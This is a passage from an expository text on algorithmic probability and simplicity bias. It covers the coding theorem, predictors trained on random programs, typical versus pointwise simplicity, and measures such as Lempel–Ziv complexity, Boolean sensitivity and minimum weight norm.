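Suppose that K(x) is 50, K(y) is 60 and c is 20. The coding theorem then places P(x) between 2^−50 and 2^−30, and P(y) between 2^−60 and 2^−40. Because these ranges overlap, the theorem doesn't determine which output is more likely. Even though x is ten bits simpler, y could be a thousand times as likely. If K(y) were 80, P(y) could be at most 2^−60, and x would be at least a thousand times as likely as y.

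A change of machine has a similar effect on complexity itself. If d is 20, x could have complexity 70 on the other machine and y could have 40. Two strings are guaranteed to keep their order only if their complexities differ by more than 40 bits. This hardly matters for strings of millions of bits, because their complexities can differ by millions. But the complexities of 32-bit strings may span a range no wider than the constants.

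A universal machine with a bad constant is easy to build. We can modify any universal machine so that a first bit of 0 makes it print our irregular 32-bit string and halt, while a first bit of 1 makes it run the rest of the input as before. The modified machine is still universal, but on random input it prints the irregular string at least half the time, and every other string becomes one bit more complex. The invariance theorem still holds, because a program that makes the original machine simulate the modified one has to contain the irregular string. Changing the machine in this way has the same effect as relabelling the code, and researchers disagree about which machine, if any, is a neutral choice.

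The distribution of the random bits matters less here than for small decoders. In the previous section, a coin that gave 1 nine times out of ten made one of the longest codewords the most likely. *Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for Solomonoff's version of algorithmic probability, a biased source of bits on one universal machine gives exactly the same output distribution as a fair coin on some other universal machine. The source must be computable and give every finite program a positive probability, and the probability of any particular bit sequence must approach zero as the sequence gets longer. A biased coin that meets these conditions therefore changes the output probabilities by at most a constant factor, although that factor may be large.

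### A coding theorem for symmetries

Banerjee applies the same reasoning to a different kind of random program. A symmetry here is a computable one-to-one mapping of the set of all binary strings onto itself. A symmetry that leaves only the string x in place can serve as a description of x. Banerjee asks how likely a random program is to describe such a symmetry for a given x.

When all computable symmetries are allowed, the answer is again 2^−K(x) up to a constant factor. Given a program for x, we can construct a suitable symmetry by leaving x in place and swapping every other string with the one that differs from it only in the last bit. The empty string and the string that would have been swapped with x are left over, so we swap them with each other. Conversely, given the symmetry, we can find x by trying strings in turn until one stays in place. Each translation adds only a constant number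 of bits to a program, so the classical theorem still applies.

Banerjee credits the equivalence to Trejo, Kreinovich and Longpré, who proved in 2000 that the shortest description of such a symmetry is as long as the shortest program for x, up to a constant. The 2026 paper restates their result in terms of probability and extends it to any restricted family of symmetries for which a program can find, for every string, a member that singles out that string. Whether the result can hold without that condition remains open.

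A proposition in the paper states that the new probability can be approximated from below, as P(x) can, but the proof shows this only for a constant fraction of it. Banerjee lists as an open problem whether the probability itself can be approximated this way, and predicts that in general it can't. The main equation doesn't depend on the answer. The paper offers no new prediction for someone studying a real generator, because the symmetries still come from random programs on a universal machine and the constants are still unknown.

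### Uncomputable probabilities and ordinary generators

The search in the proof gives better and better lower estimates of P(x), but we never learn how close they are, because a program that has run for a trillion steps may still halt and print x. If some program could compute P(x) to within a known factor, the coding theorem would give K(x) to within a known number of bits. We could then write a short program that prints a string with no short program, which is the contradiction from the first section with slightly larger numbers. The next-token probabilities of the compressor in the previous section were infeasible to calculate, but for a universal machine no amount of computing time is enough to calculate P(x) to within a known factor. Researchers have estimated the probabilities of short strings by running every Turing machine up to a small size, but these estimates apply only to those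 machines and the time limits used.

The proof of the upper bound uses a short program that makes the machine simulate all its own programs. Most real generators also lack this ability. A folding RNA molecule can't do it, and neither can the logic example from the first section or a decoder with four codewords. Under such a map, an output is still at least as likely as its shortest codeword, but that codeword's length need not be close to K(x). The relabelled code could therefore favour an irregular string without contradicting the coding theorem. Dingle and colleagues derived their weaker version of the theorem for maps like these.

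### Predictors trained on random programs

Drawing samples from a universal machine is much easier than calculating its probabilities, if we stop each program after a fixed time. Solomonoff's original aim was prediction. His predictor combines weighted forecasts of the next symbol from every program that fits the symbols so far. According to Grau-Moya and colleagues, if a program of N bits generates the sequence, this predictor makes fewer than N errors and then predicts the rest perfectly. It is uncomputable, but a neural network might learn to approximate it from such samples.

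Grau-Moya and colleagues generated the examples with random programs in BrainPhoque, a seven-instruction variant of the minimal programming language Brainf\*ck. They skipped unmatched brackets so that every program would run, and allowed each one 1,000 steps, 200 memory cells and at most 256 output symbols. Sampling programs non-uniformly produced "interesting" ones 137 times as often as sampling them uniformly. The networks saw only the outputs, one symbol at a time, and learned to give the next symbol a high probability. In theory, the predictor with the lowest average loss on such data is the mixture of all the sampled programs, each weighted by its probability. A network matches this predictor only if it can represent the mixture and training finds it.

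The experiment compared five network architectures, including transformers and LSTMs (an older design that carries a memory from one symbol to the next), each in three sizes. Larger networks predicted better, and sequences from longer programs were harder to predict. Every network beat a baseline calculated from a shortened version of the program that produced the sequence. Grau-Moya and colleagues describe this baseline as a loose upper limit on the loss of Solomonoff's predictor. The predictor's actual loss may be much lower, so beating the baseline doesn't show that the networks came close to the ideal.

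A separate test used sources that produce each bit from a varying number of the preceding bits, and for which the best possible predictor is known. Trained directly on these sources, the largest transformer matched the optimal predictor and the largest LSTM came close. On sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times the training length, the transformers failed and the LSTMs did best.

Some of what the networks learned from random programs transferred to other data. Transformers trained only on program outputs gained a little accuracy on 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. LSTMs transferred best to the sources with a known optimum. These results show that outputs of random programs share patterns that a network can learn and reuse. The experiments didn't test the coding theorem, because they didn't compare the frequency of individual outputs with their complexity.

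Bloem replaced the random programs with neural networks that had random weights, passed random characters through several of them in turn, and trained a transformer on the output. Without further training, the transformer predicted six simple datasets better than chance. On some of them it also beat a Markov model, which predicts each character from how often it has followed the preceding few. Larger transformers did better. A transformer pretrained this way also learned faster and generalised better when Bloem then trained it on real data. On some of Bloem's artificial test sources, however, the Markov model still predicted better than the transformer, although these were designed to have better solutions.

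Two papers from 2026 vary the design. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* uses a language like that of Grau-Moya and colleagues, but a generator searches for the programs, and each program also receives random input, so it can produce many different outputs. In *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer*, Xu, Yang and colleagues trained a small transformer to execute random programs step by step. Their transformer is given the program, whereas the predictors above are given only an output and predict what comes next. The trained transformer correctly ran human-written programs, including binary multiplication.

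*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) shows that how much it matters that a trained network only approximates the ideal predictor depends on the complexity of the source. Let η be the number of bits by which the network's average loss on a whole sequence exceeds the ideal. Averaged over sources in proportion to their prior probability, the extra prediction error is at most about 0.7η. For a single source of complexity K, it can be as large as η × 2^K, up to a constant factor. If η is a thousandth of a bit, η × 2^K is about 0.03 for a source of 5 bits and about a million for a source of 30 bits.

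Such a large error can go unnoticed in training because the source rarely appears in the training data. Suppose a source always begins with a run of symbols that has a probability of one in a billion in that data. If a network guessed at random for the million symbols after that run, its average loss would rise by at most a thousandth of a bit. Li and Teng, who drafted their proofs with AI tools and checked them themselves, show that errors of this size are possible on infinitely many sources. They suggest giving important but rare kinds of source a larger share of the training data, since the limit on the error then depends on that share instead of the original probability.

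The choice of machine is a more serious problem here. If training uses programs for one universal machine and the test uses programs for another, with complexities that differ by up to d bits, Li and Teng's limit on the average error includes the term 4^d × η. If d is 20, this term is about a trillion times η.

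## Checking whether the typical output is simple

Suppose we roll a ten-sided die a hundred times, writing 1 for each ten and 0 for any other number. This map from rolls to 100-bit strings is many-to-one, and its most likely output is also one of the simplest, a hundred zeros. Any particular string with ten 1s is about 3.5 billion times less likely. But a hundred zeros comes up only about once in 38,000 attempts, while 13% of attempts give a string with exactly ten 1s, because there are about 17 trillion such strings.

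The coding theorem also compares single outputs, so it leaves the same question open for random programs. "Random inputs yield simple outputs" can mean three things:

- A given simple output is more likely than a given complex one. This is pointwise bias.
- Outputs drawn through the map are simpler on average than outputs picked uniformly from the list of possible outputs.
- Most draws are simple in absolute terms, meaning that their complexity falls below a threshold chosen in advance. This is typical-output bias.

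The die shows a pointwise bias towards strings with few 1s. It isn't a perfect simplicity bias, since a string of a hundred 1s is as simple as a string of a hundred 0s but has a probability of only 10^−100. The strings it produces are also simpler on average than uniformly picked ones. Specifying a string with ten 1s takes at most about 44 bits, plus short descriptions of the numbers 100 and 10, by a bound in *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness*. A uniformly picked string usually needs close to 100 bits. Whether a string with ten 1s counts as simple depends on the threshold.

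One formula links the three claims. If N(K) is the number of outputs with complexity K, the probability that a draw has complexity K is

P(K) = N(K) × (the average of P(x) over those outputs).

Pointwise bias concerns only the average probability of the outputs at each complexity level. The level's total probability also depends on how many outputs it contains. If each extra unit of complexity makes outputs ten times less likely on average but there are twenty times as many of them, the total probability doubles.

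### Random typing with a stop symbol

Suppose a monkey types on a keyboard with 26 letters and a space, hitting each of the 27 keys with equal probability. A word is whatever the monkey types before the next space. As in *The Random Division of the Unit Interval and the Approximate -1 Exponent* (2015), a space with no letter directly before it counts as a word of length zero. A particular word of L letters has probability 1/27^(L+1), so each extra letter makes a word 27 times less likely.

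| Letters | Number of words | Probability of each | Probability of this length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 in 27 | 3.7% |
| 1 | 26 | 1 in 729 | 3.6% |
| 5 | 12 million | 1 in 387 million | 3.1% |
| 26 | 6 × 10^36 | 1 in 4 × 10^38 | 1.4% |

Each extra letter multiplies the number of words by 26 and divides each word's probability by 27, so the values in the last column fall by less than 4% per letter. The first space comes at the 27th keystroke on average, so the average word is 26 letters long. The most likely length is still zero, and about half of all words have 18 letters or fewer.

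The monkey is more likely to type any given short word than any given longer one, yet most of the words it types are longer than nearly all English words. They are still short compared with words picked uniformly from all possible words of up to 50 letters. Those almost always have 49 or 50 letters, while the monkey's words within that limit average about 17.

Short words are more likely only because a space ends the word. A word and its closing space form a codeword in a prefix code with 27 symbols, and whatever the monkey types afterwards doesn't change the word. If the monkey typed a fixed number of letters with no stop symbol, all texts would be equally likely. The space doesn't make patterned words more likely, so a word of eight a's is as likely as any other eight-letter word.

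If the space has probability s, the average word has (1 − s)/s letters. When s is 1/1000, the average is 999 letters, even though each extra letter still makes a particular word about 26 times less likely. A graph of word probability against length would look nearly the same for the two typewriters, but typical words from one would be almost 40 times longer than those from the other.

Miller (1957), in *Some Effects of Intermittent Silence*, wanted to explain Zipf's law, the observation that a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank from most to least common. He imagined a monkey typing at random that hits the space bar with probability 0.18, a value taken from English, and never twice in a row. Its words average about 5.6 letters. When he ranked them by length, a word's probability was roughly 0.11 divided by its rank, close to the 0.10 that George Zipf had found for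 most natural languages.

The same two rates explain this result. With each added letter, a word's rank grows by a factor of about 26 and its probability falls by a factor of 26/0.82, or about 32. Because both change exponentially with length, one is a power of the other, and probability is roughly proportional to 1/rank^1.06. *Random Text, Zipf's Law, Critical Length, and Implications for Large Language Models* (2025) derives this exponent for any alphabet size and space probability. The exponent exceeds 1 because each added letter reduces a word's probability by a slightly larger factor than it increases the number of possible words, which is also why long words don't take up all the probability.

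Miller concluded that Zipf's law can be explained without assuming that speakers minimize effort. *Random Texts Do Not Exhibit the Real Zipf's Law-Like Rank Distribution* (Ferrer-i-Cancho and Elvevåg, 2010) compared each of ten English texts with random texts of the same length in words. No version of random typing it tested matched the real word frequencies, even when the probability of every character came from the real text. When all letters are equally likely, words of the same length have the same probability, so word frequencies fall in steps instead of falling more smoothly as they do in real texts.

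*Optimal coding and the origins of Zipfian laws* (2019) objects instead to the inference that efficiency is irrelevant. Random typing can't show this, because its most probable words are the shortest, as in an efficient code. Miller himself remarked that his monkeys encode information as well as their constraints allow. These disputes concern human language and don't affect the counting.

When letters have unequal probabilities, a word's length no longer determines its probability. If e has probability 0.1 and z has probability 0.001, "ee" is ten times as likely as "z".

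### A code whose typical outputs are small

Peter Elias's gamma code gives every positive whole number a codeword. To encode a number with n binary digits, we write n − 1 zeros followed by the number in binary. The number 5 is 101 in binary, so its codeword is 00101. The decoder counts the zeros before the first 1, then reads that many digits after the 1.

| Numbers | Codeword length | Probability of each | Total probability |
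|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 and 3 | 3 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| 4 to 7 | 5 | 1/32 | 1/8 |
| 8 to 15 | 7 | 1/128 | 1/16 |
| 2^k to 2^(k+1) − 1 | 2k + 1 | 2^−(2k+1) | 2^−(k+1) |

Each row has twice as many numbers as the one above it, but each number is a quarter as likely, so the row's total probability is half as large. Seven draws in eight give a number below 8, and only about one in a thousand gives 1,024 or more. In this case, each small number is more likely than each large one, and the typical output is also small.

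This code also has a stop symbol, the 1 that ends the run of zeros. Each flip during the run has a 1-in-2 chance of ending it, whereas each keystroke on the typewriter has only a 1-in-27 chance of ending the word. A related code in the *Lecture notes* follows each bit of a string with a marker, 0 for "continue" or 1 for "stop". Each n-bit string then has a 2n-bit codeword, which has probability 2^−2n. There are 2^n such strings, so their total probability is 2^−n, which again halves with each extra bit.

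An average can hide how small the typical output is. Half of all draws give the number 1, but the average number drawn is infinite because the table has infinitely many rows and each adds between 1/2 and 3/4 to the average. The average codeword length, however, is only three bits. "Average complexity" therefore depends heavily on whether the scale is the number itself or its codeword length, so the median or the full distribution is safer to report.

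### Outputs that multiply as fast as they become rare

An exact balance lies between these two cases and their opposites. Suppose a map has complexity levels from 0 to 99, with 2^K outputs at level K, each with probability 2^−K/100. The two powers cancel, so each level has a total probability of 1%. A given output at level 10 is 2^80 times as likely as one at level 90, but a draw is equally likely to come from either level.

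The average level of a draw is 49.5. Picking uniformly from the list of outputs would give an average of about 98, because half of all outputs are at level 99 and a quarter are at level 98. The map therefore halves the average complexity, but only one draw in ten comes from the ten simplest levels.

Small changes in the number of outputs upset this balance. In the next table, the probability of a single output is always proportional to 2^−K.

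| Outputs at level K | Draws from the ten simplest levels | Draws from the ten most complex levels |
|---|---|---|
| 2^(0.9K) | 50% | 0.1% |
| 2^K | 10% | 10% |
| 2^(1.1K) | 0.1% | 50% |

On a graph of log P(x) against K, the three maps would give parallel lines, even though the first mostly produces simple outputs and the last mostly complex ones. The middle row is close to what researchers have measured in some untrained neural networks.

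Dingle and colleagues warned about this possibility. For neural networks, it means that random weights may not usually give a simple function, even though each simple function is more likely than each complex one.

Dingle and colleagues also tested a family of maps built from 20 × 20 matrices by dividing the mean complexity of all distinct outputs by the mean complexity of outputs produced by random inputs. They took a ratio well above 1 as a sign of simplicity bias. The balanced map above has a ratio of about 2, so it would pass this test even though its draws are spread evenly over all levels.

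A high concentration of probability doesn't show that the typical output is simple either. For RNA molecules of 55 nucleotides, the same paper reports that fewer than 0.1% of the possible structures account for half of all sequences, but 0.1% of about 10^13 structures is still ten billion. We would need to know how complex those structures are to tell whether a typical one is simple.

### Complexity levels on a universal machine

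By the coding theorem, a random program produces each output of complexity k with probability about 2^−k. At most 2^k outputs have this complexity, because each needs its own shortest program of k bits. Their total probability is therefore at most about a constant that doesn't depend on k, so this first count would allow every complexity level to be equally likely, as in the balanced example.

However, the programs form a prefix code, so they can't use all the strings of every length. *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015) uses the Kraft inequality to show that the terms 2^−K(x) for all outputs sum to at most 1. Infinitely many complexity levels can't each have the same positive share of that sum, so the total for each level must eventually fall.

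The *Lecture notes* derive the rate from a sharper count. Let D be the number of k-bit programs that halt. If we feed coin flips to the machine, it runs one of these programs with probability D × 2^−k. A second machine that runs the same programs but prints each program's length instead of its output therefore prints k with the same probability.

The universal machine can imitate this second machine, so its own probability of printing k is at least a constant fraction of D × 2^−k. By the coding theorem, that probability is at most about 2^−K(k), where K(k) is the complexity of the number k itself. Hence D is at most about 2^(k − K(k)). Every output of complexity k has a halting program of k bits, so there are no more than D such outputs, and each has a probability of about 2^−k. Up to a constant factor,

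P(K = k) ≤ 2^(k − K(k)) × 2^−k = 2^−K(k).

This bound falls very slowly as the level rises. Most numbers near 1,000 take about 10 bits to specify and most numbers near 1,000,000 take about 20, plus a few bits to mark where the number ends. A single output at level 1,000,000 is 2^999,000 times rarer than one at level 1,000, but the bound for the whole level is typically only a few thousand times lower. There are also a thousand times as many levels between 1,000,000 and 2,000,000 as between 1,000 and 2,000, which makes up for most of that drop.

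The *Lecture notes* prove a matching lower bound only for an average over neighbouring levels. A single level can be empty, because some universal machines only have programs with an even number of bits. The bound is also uneven because some large numbers, such as 2^1000, have very short descriptions, and levels near them can hold far more probability than most levels of that size.

*The Tsallis entropy and the Shannon entropy of a universal probability* (Tadaki, 2008) proves that the sum of K(x) × 2^−K(x) over all outputs is infinite. By the coding theorem, the average complexity of a random program's output is therefore infinite. If the sum were finite, we could divide its terms by a constant to get a set of probabilities that a program can approximate from below. A universal machine gives each output at least a fixed fraction of its probability under any such set. K(x) × 2^−K(x) would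 then be at most a constant times 2^−K(x), so K(x) could never exceed that constant, but complexities have no upper limit.

The median is finite, but the choice of machine can make it as large as we like. Suppose the modified machine in the previous section responded to a first bit of 0 by copying the next million bits to its output instead of printing the irregular string. It would still be universal, but at least half of its random inputs would produce a string of a million random bits. Fewer than one in a thousand of these strings has a complexity below 999,990 bits.

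### Asking for the complexity distribution

Anyone reading a plot of output probability against complexity should also ask for the distribution of complexity over random draws. The plot usually has one dot per output, so an output that came up in half of all draws gets the same dot as one that came up once. To get the distribution, we draw random inputs and make a histogram of the approximate complexity of their outputs. This is often easier than making the plot. A few thousand draws can give a usable histogram even if no output repeats, while estimating a probability of one in a billion by counting takes billions of draws.

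The histogram should include repeated outputs, because removing them shifts it towards the complex ones. *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication* (2019) illustrates this effect. It compares the messages that neural networks develop with randomly typed messages, and rejects any random message that has already been typed. The most likely random message is the end symbol alone, but it can appear only once, so later messages have to be longer.

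If it is possible to sample uniformly from the list of outputs, a second histogram, made from those samples, will show how much of the simplicity comes from the map. For the die, the plot would show a hundred zeros as the most likely string. In a histogram of the number of 1s, the die's draws would cluster around ten, with almost none at zero, while uniformly picked strings would cluster around fifty.

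## Choosing a measure of simplicity

The histograms in the previous section require a complexity value for each output. Counting 1s was enough for the die, but it can't distinguish one string that is half 1s from another. Researchers use several other measures, and a generator can show a strong simplicity bias under one of them and none under another.

Three strings of 16 bits bring out the differences:

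`0000000000000000`

`0101010101010101`

`0110100110010110`

Each string is also the truth table of a logic rule with four inputs a, b, c and d. It lists the rule's outputs for the 16 possible input combinations in counting order, from 0000 to 1111. The first rule is "always false". The second is "copy d", because d, the last input, alternates between 0 and 1 in this order. The third is parity, which outputs 1 when an odd number of inputs are 1.

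| Measure | Always false | Copy d | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lempel–Ziv complexity | 4 | 12 | 28 |
| Share of 1s | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Shortest formula using "and", "or" and "not" | 0 | 1 | 16 |
| Shortest formula if "exactly one of" is also allowed | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Average sensitivity | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Polynomial degree, ordinary arithmetic | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Polynomial degree, arithmetic modulo 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

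"Always false" ranks first in every row. Parity ties with "copy d" in two rows, but its average sensitivity of 4 is the highest possible for a rule with four inputs.

Kolmogorov complexity has no row because it is uncomputable, but it accounts for any regularity that a short program can use. Parity has a short program that starts with 0 and repeatedly appends a copy of the string with every bit flipped. This gives 0, 01, 0110, 01101001 and then the table above. For 20 inputs the table has about a million bits, and the same program prints it with more repetitions. In any ordinary programming language, however, the program is longer than a 16-bit string, so it is short only relative to long parity tables. For short tables, K(x) depends mostly on the choice of universal machine.

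### Lempel–Ziv complexity

Dingle and colleagues mostly use a measure based on an algorithm that Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv published in 1976. The algorithm reads a string from left to right and cuts it into words. It extends each word until the word is no longer a copy of something that began earlier in the string, then starts the next one. If N(x) is the number of words and n is the length of the string, the complexity is

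C_LZ(x) = log₂ n, if x is all 0s or all 1s;

C_LZ(x) = log₂ n × [N(x) + N(x reversed)] / 2, otherwise.

A string with many repeats has few words, so it counts as simple. The factor log₂ n is roughly the number of bits needed to specify where in the string a word was copied from.

For our strings, log₂ 16 is 4. The algorithm cuts the alternating string into 0 | 1 | 01010101010101. The third word copies from the start of the string and runs to the end, since a copy may overlap its source. The reversed string also has three words, so the complexity is 4 × 3 = 12. Parity becomes

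0 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1100 | 1011 | 0,

which is seven words. The last one is a repeat that the end of the string cuts short, but it still counts. This table reads the same backwards, so its complexity is 4 × 7 = 28.

The constant string splits into two words, 0 | 000000000000000, which would give it a complexity of 8, although a single 0 is only one word. Dingle and colleagues treat this as an artefact and set the value to 4, because a program that prints a constant string needs little more than the string's length, which takes about log₂ n bits.

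Averaging over both reading directions allows half-words, which gives more distinct values, but the 65,536 strings of 16 bits still share only about a dozen values. The ranking is also unreliable at this length. The first 16 bits of the irregular string from the first section, 1001101011110010, split into six words read forwards and seven read backwards, which gives a complexity of 26. Parity therefore has a slightly higher measured complexity than this string, which has no visible rule.

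Longer tables correct this mistake. The parity table has 32 bits and 9 words with five inputs, and 64 bits and 11 words with six. If each further doubling adds two more words, a parity table of 1,024 bits has 19 words, while a sequence of 1,024 coin flips has roughly a hundred.

A short program can generate the digits of π, but the digits have hardly more repetition than coin flips, so their Lempel–Ziv complexity stays close to the maximum however many digits are included. Dingle and colleagues therefore restrict their predictions to "well behaved" maps, meaning maps for which such pseudorandom outputs don't make up a large fraction of the total.

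A cruder measure is the entropy −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), where p is the share of 1s. It is 0 for a constant string and 1 bit per symbol for a balanced one. It ignores order, so alternation, parity and most coin-flip sequences all score near the maximum. It is still useful as a control, because a string with very few 1s also tends to have few Lempel–Ziv words. An apparent bias towards compressible strings may therefore be only a bias towards unbalanced ones.

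### The order of the rows

A logic rule becomes a string only when we choose an order for the rows of its truth table, and the Lempel–Ziv value depends on that choice. "Copy a" is the same rule as "copy d" with a different variable name, yet the four copying rules get different values:

| Rule | Table in counting order | Lempel–Ziv complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Copy a | 0000000011111111 | 12 |
| Copy b | 0000111100001111 | 16 |
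| Copy c | 0011001100110011 | 16 |
| Copy d | 0101010101010101 | 12 |

Listing the table's rows in a different order can change which of two rules is simpler. Engineers often use Gray code order, in which each row differs from the one before in a single input. Parity changes whenever one input changes, so its table in this order is 0101010101010101, and its complexity falls from 28 to 12. The table for "copy d" becomes 0110011001100110, which has a complexity of 16. Parity is therefore simpler than "copy d" in Gray code order, although "copy d" is much simpler in counting order.

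Reordering a table's rows can change its Kolmogorov complexity by at most the length of a program that does the reordering. That program is short for the Gray code, but an arbitrary order of 16 rows takes about 44 bits to specify, nearly three times the size of the table. A researcher who picked the order after seeing the outputs could therefore make almost any rule look simple.

Averaging over all 24 orders of the four variables partly solves this problem. Every copying rule then scores 14, while parity still scores 28 because it treats all the variables alike. *Algorithmic Information Theory for Graph Edge Grouping and Substructure Analysis* (Potestades, 2026) applied the same idea to graphs, which are networks of nodes and edges whose tables of connections depend on how we number the nodes. The study measured how much each edge contributed to a graph's estimated complexity, averaged over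 every possible numbering. In 29 of 30 artificial graphs, the edge joining the two halves had the highest average. The study stopped at 12 nodes because the number of possible numberings grows so fast, already reaching 479 million at that size. Averaging over variable orders also doesn't settle whether to list the inputs in counting order or Gray code order.

Outputs that aren't strings must be encoded as strings before their Lempel–Ziv complexity can be measured, and the choice of encoding could also change the values for the same outputs. Dingle and colleagues turned each RNA structure into bits by writing 00 for an unpaired nucleotide, and 10 and 01 for the two ends of a bond.

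### Formulas, sensitivity and degree

Some measures apply to the rule itself, so they don't depend on the order of its rows. One is the length of the shortest Boolean formula for the rule, counted as the number of times variables appear in it. "Copy d" has a length of one. Parity for two inputs is "(a and not b) or (not a and b)", which has a length of four. To get parity for four inputs, we replace a in this formula with the parity of a and b, and b with the parity of c and d. Each of these two parities appears twice and has a length of four, so the total is 16. V. M. Khrapchenko proved in 1971 that no formula for four-input parity that uses only "and", "or" and "not" is shorter.

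If we add "exactly one of" to the permitted operations, parity needs each variable only once and its length falls to 4. Formula length therefore depends on which operations are permitted, just as K(x) depends on the universal machine. Finding the shortest formula is also hard in general. An exhaustive search works for four inputs, but there are 2^(2^n) rules for n inputs, or about 10^19 for six.

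Sensitivity measures how easily a rule's answer changes. For each input, we count the bits that would change the answer if flipped one at a time, then average the counts over all inputs. The result is 0 for "always false" and 1 for "copy d". For parity it is 4, since every flip changes the answer. A rule picked at random averages 2, because a flip changes its answer half the time. By this measure, parity is more complex than a typical random rule.

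Low sensitivity doesn't guarantee a short description either. Suppose a rule with 20 inputs outputs 1 on a randomly chosen 1% of its roughly one million rows. Its average sensitivity is about 0.4, lower than that of "copy d", but specifying those rows takes about 85,000 bits.

Polynomial degree is closely related to average sensitivity. If we write true and false as −1 and +1, every rule is a unique sum of products of its inputs, each multiplied by a coefficient. The rule's degree is the number of inputs in the largest product. Parity is the single product abcd, so its degree is 4. This sum is a Fourier decomposition, in which products of more inputs correspond to higher frequencies. If we weight each product by the square of its coefficient, the average degree of the products equals the rule's average sensitivity.

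The degree depends on the arithmetic. With values 0 and 1 and addition modulo 2, parity is a + b + c + d, which has degree 1. The largest degree can also give too much weight to a rare event. "a and b and c and d" has degree 4 in both kinds of arithmetic, but it equals 0 on 15 of the 16 rows and its average sensitivity is only 1/2. Measures for neural networks therefore usually average over degrees or frequencies instead of taking the largest.

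### Measures for neural networks

Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, measured the functions computed by networks with random weights. For a network with two numbers as its input, they evaluated the output on a regular grid, which gives a greyscale picture of the function. They then split the picture into waves and computed the average frequency,

C_Fourier = (sum of coefficient × frequency) / (sum of coefficients).

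One measure breaks a function into waves and counts it as simple if most of its weight is at low frequencies, as it is for smooth functions. A second uses polynomials of increasing degree instead of waves. A third uses the size of the dictionary that a Lempel–Ziv algorithm builds while reading the function's values on a grid.

Teney and colleagues found the three measures closely correlated across random networks, but the pictures showed that different designs produce distinctive patterns that none of the measures captures. Measures that correlate across random networks can also disagree about a particular function. For example, a function that is 0 on the left half of a line and 1 on the right has a very short description, but its coefficients fall only as 1/frequency, so its average frequency depends on the highest frequency we include. The average is about 17 if we include frequencies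 up to 100, and about 122 if we go up to 1,000. Comparisons of average frequency therefore need to use the same grid throughout.

A grid is impossible for image classifiers. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, and ten grid points for each would mean 10^3072 images. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, get round this by measuring the network along lines between real images. They blend one image gradually into another, record the network's output at points along the way and fit a sum of polynomials to it. The effective degree of the fit is

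ED = sum over k of k × |c_k|,

where c_k is the coefficient of the polynomial of degree k. They average this over many pairs of images. For text, where half a word makes no sense, they blend the numerical vectors that represent the words.

Suppose the fit has coefficients 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 at degrees 0, 1 and 5. The effective degree is 0.4 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.9. If we double all the network's outputs, it classifies every image as before, but its effective degree rises to 1.8. A normalised version, which divides by the sum of the |c_k|, stays at 0.9.

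If the network computes a polynomial, restricting it to a random line almost never lowers its degree, so measuring along random lines still ranks polynomials by degree. Zhang and colleagues prove this but leave open how far it extends to other functions. Across 27 training configurations of one image classifier, effective degree correlated with the gap between training and test accuracy more strongly than did the size of the weights or two measures of how sharply the error rises when the weights change. Zhang and colleagues reported the better of the raw and normalised versions of effective degree, although they also tuned the sharpness measures. Using noise instead of real images to choose the lines weakened the correlation slightly.

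Effective degree depends only on what the network computes. Other measures use the weights themselves. One is the learning coefficient, which is relevant to why many weight settings give the same function. The simplest is the weight norm, which measures the total size of the weights. A network can usually compute the same function with larger weights, so we learn little about the function from the norm of one network. The smallest norm with which any network can compute the function is more informative.

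Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves that for one class of networks this minimum follows K(f), the length of the shortest program for the function f:

min ‖θ‖ₚᵖ / δᵖ ≈ K(f) / log₂ K(f).

Here ‖θ‖ₚᵖ is the sum of the weights' absolute values, each raised to the power p, and every weight is a multiple of a fixed step δ. The ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows.

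Since every non-zero weight is at least δ in size, the left side is at least the number of non-zero weights. Each of these weights carries information mainly through its position, which takes about log₂ K(f) bits to specify in a large table. A list of the positions and values is a program for the function, so the norm can't be much smaller than the formula allows. To prove the opposite bound, Musat stores the bits of the shortest program in the pattern of zero and non-zero weights and adds a small circuit that reads and runs them.

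The result requires a network that can apply the same layers any number of times with unlimited working memory. Most networks in use have a fixed depth. Musat points to earlier results for those networks, which relate weights to circuit size or to the length of a restricted kind of formula. Convergence to the limit is also slow. For a program of a million bits, the limiting formula gives about 50,000 non-zero weights, but the construction needs about 375,000 with the table size used in the proof. Because only the ratio approaches 1, the norm can't reliably rank two functions whose complexities differ by a small percentage.

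The theorem concerns the network with the smallest norm, and Musat's attempt to extend it to random weights mostly failed. When the weights are drawn independently and the networks grow without limit, either networks with a small norm become vanishingly rare or almost no networks produce an output. In the first case, the draws could still give a sensible distribution over programs, but this remains an open question. The theorem therefore supports using a small minimum norm as a sign of simplicity, but it doesn't predict a simplicity bias in random networks.

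### Estimating complexity from small Turing machines

The coding theorem method is another way to estimate K(x) for short strings. By Levin's theorem, P(x) is about 2^−K(x) on a universal machine, so if we could estimate P(x) by running programs, −log₂ P(x) would be an estimate of K(x). Hector Zenil, Jean-Paul Delahaye and their co-authors do this with small Turing machines. A Turing machine moves along a tape of cells, following a table that specifies what to do for each combination of its current state and the symbol in the current cell.

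With n states and two symbols, the table has 2n entries. For each entry, the machine either writes a symbol, moves left or right and enters one of the n states, which gives 4n options, or writes a symbol and halts, which gives 2 more. So there are (4n + 2)^(2n) machines.

With one state, there are 36 such machines. Each starts on a tape of 0s, so its behavior depends only on its instruction for reading a 0. In 12 machines, that instruction is to halt, after printing 0 in six of them and 1 in the other six. The remaining 24 move to a new blank cell in the same state and repeat this forever. Among the machines that halt, each output has a frequency of 1/2, so its estimated complexity is 1 bit.

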